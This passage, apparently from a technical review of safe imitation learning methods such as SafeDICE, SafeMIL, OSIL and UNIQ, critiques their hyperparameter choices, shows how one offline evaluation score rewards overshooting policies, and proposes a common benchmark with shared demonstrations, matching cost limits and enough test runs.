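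Jang and colleagues call SafeDICE "hyperparameter-free" because it computes α from the data, which removes an important choice. But a user still has to set the learning rate and the gradient penalty, and the penalty affects the estimate of α. The newer methods also have settings that users must choose. OSIL's penalty setting is twice as high in the velocity tasks as in navigation, and SafeMIL's segments are twice as long in navigation as in the velocity tasks. Burnwal and colleagues don't describe a way to choose these values from unlabeled data. Someone with a new task, such as driving, which involves both speed limits and obstacles, would not know which values to use.

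An obvious substitute for trials is to hold back some of the labeled unsafe trajectories and check how unlikely their actions are under each policy, compared with the unlabeled actions. One possible score is

E_U[log π(a|s)] − E_N[log π(a|s)].

At the junction, the cloned policy scores 0.09 and the safe policy 0.77, so the score ranks those two correctly. But a policy that takes the detour 98 percent of the time and each of the other options 1 percent scores 1.65. The score keeps rising as the policy becomes more extreme, so it would favor settings that overshoot. A cost model learned from the same labels wouldn't solve this, because its errors would carry over into the evaluation.

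A few trajectories with known costs would help more, as would a simulator like the one Seo and colleagues used before their robot trials. Both add information that is not available in the original problem. Without them, the most defensible approach is to choose settings on other tasks and keep them fixed.

### A common test

A fair comparison would use the same demonstrations for every method and hide the true labels only from the learners. The experimenters could then vary one property at a time, such as the unsafe share, the number of intermediate-cost trajectories or the kinds of violation the labels cover. They should also report the estimate of α beside the true unsafe share, and the cost of a policy cloned from the safe trajectories alone, both of which are missing from the original SafeDICE experiments.

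Each method should get the same number of tuning attempts, on tasks that don't count toward the results. The comparison should also include UNIQ, SafeMIL and OSIL, since none of these papers compares any two of them.

Comparisons also require the same cost limit. SafeDICE's mean cost in DexDICE's version of Point-Goal is about 39, which counts as safe under the limit of 40. In a similar task in the UNIQ experiments, its cost with an even mixture was 36, which counts as unsafe under the limit of 25. Papers should therefore report raw costs as well as the number of tasks within a limit. They should also use enough test runs to measure rare accidents. The worst 20 percent of the 50 runs per policy in the SafeMIL experiments is only ten runs, while the worst 10 percent of the 500 in the SafeDICE experiments is 50.

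A much smaller experiment could show why SafeDICE's results changed: train it with the original settings and with the SafeMIL settings, each on both the original demonstrations and the SafeMIL data. If SafeDICE regained its advantage over cloning on both datasets with the original settings, the settings would be the main cause. If it had the advantage only on the original demonstrations, regardless of settings, the data would be the main cause. Seo and colleagues report that one DexDICE training run takes four to six hours on a single RTX 5090 graphics card. If SafeDICE takes about as long, five runs of each of the four combinations would take three to five days per task.
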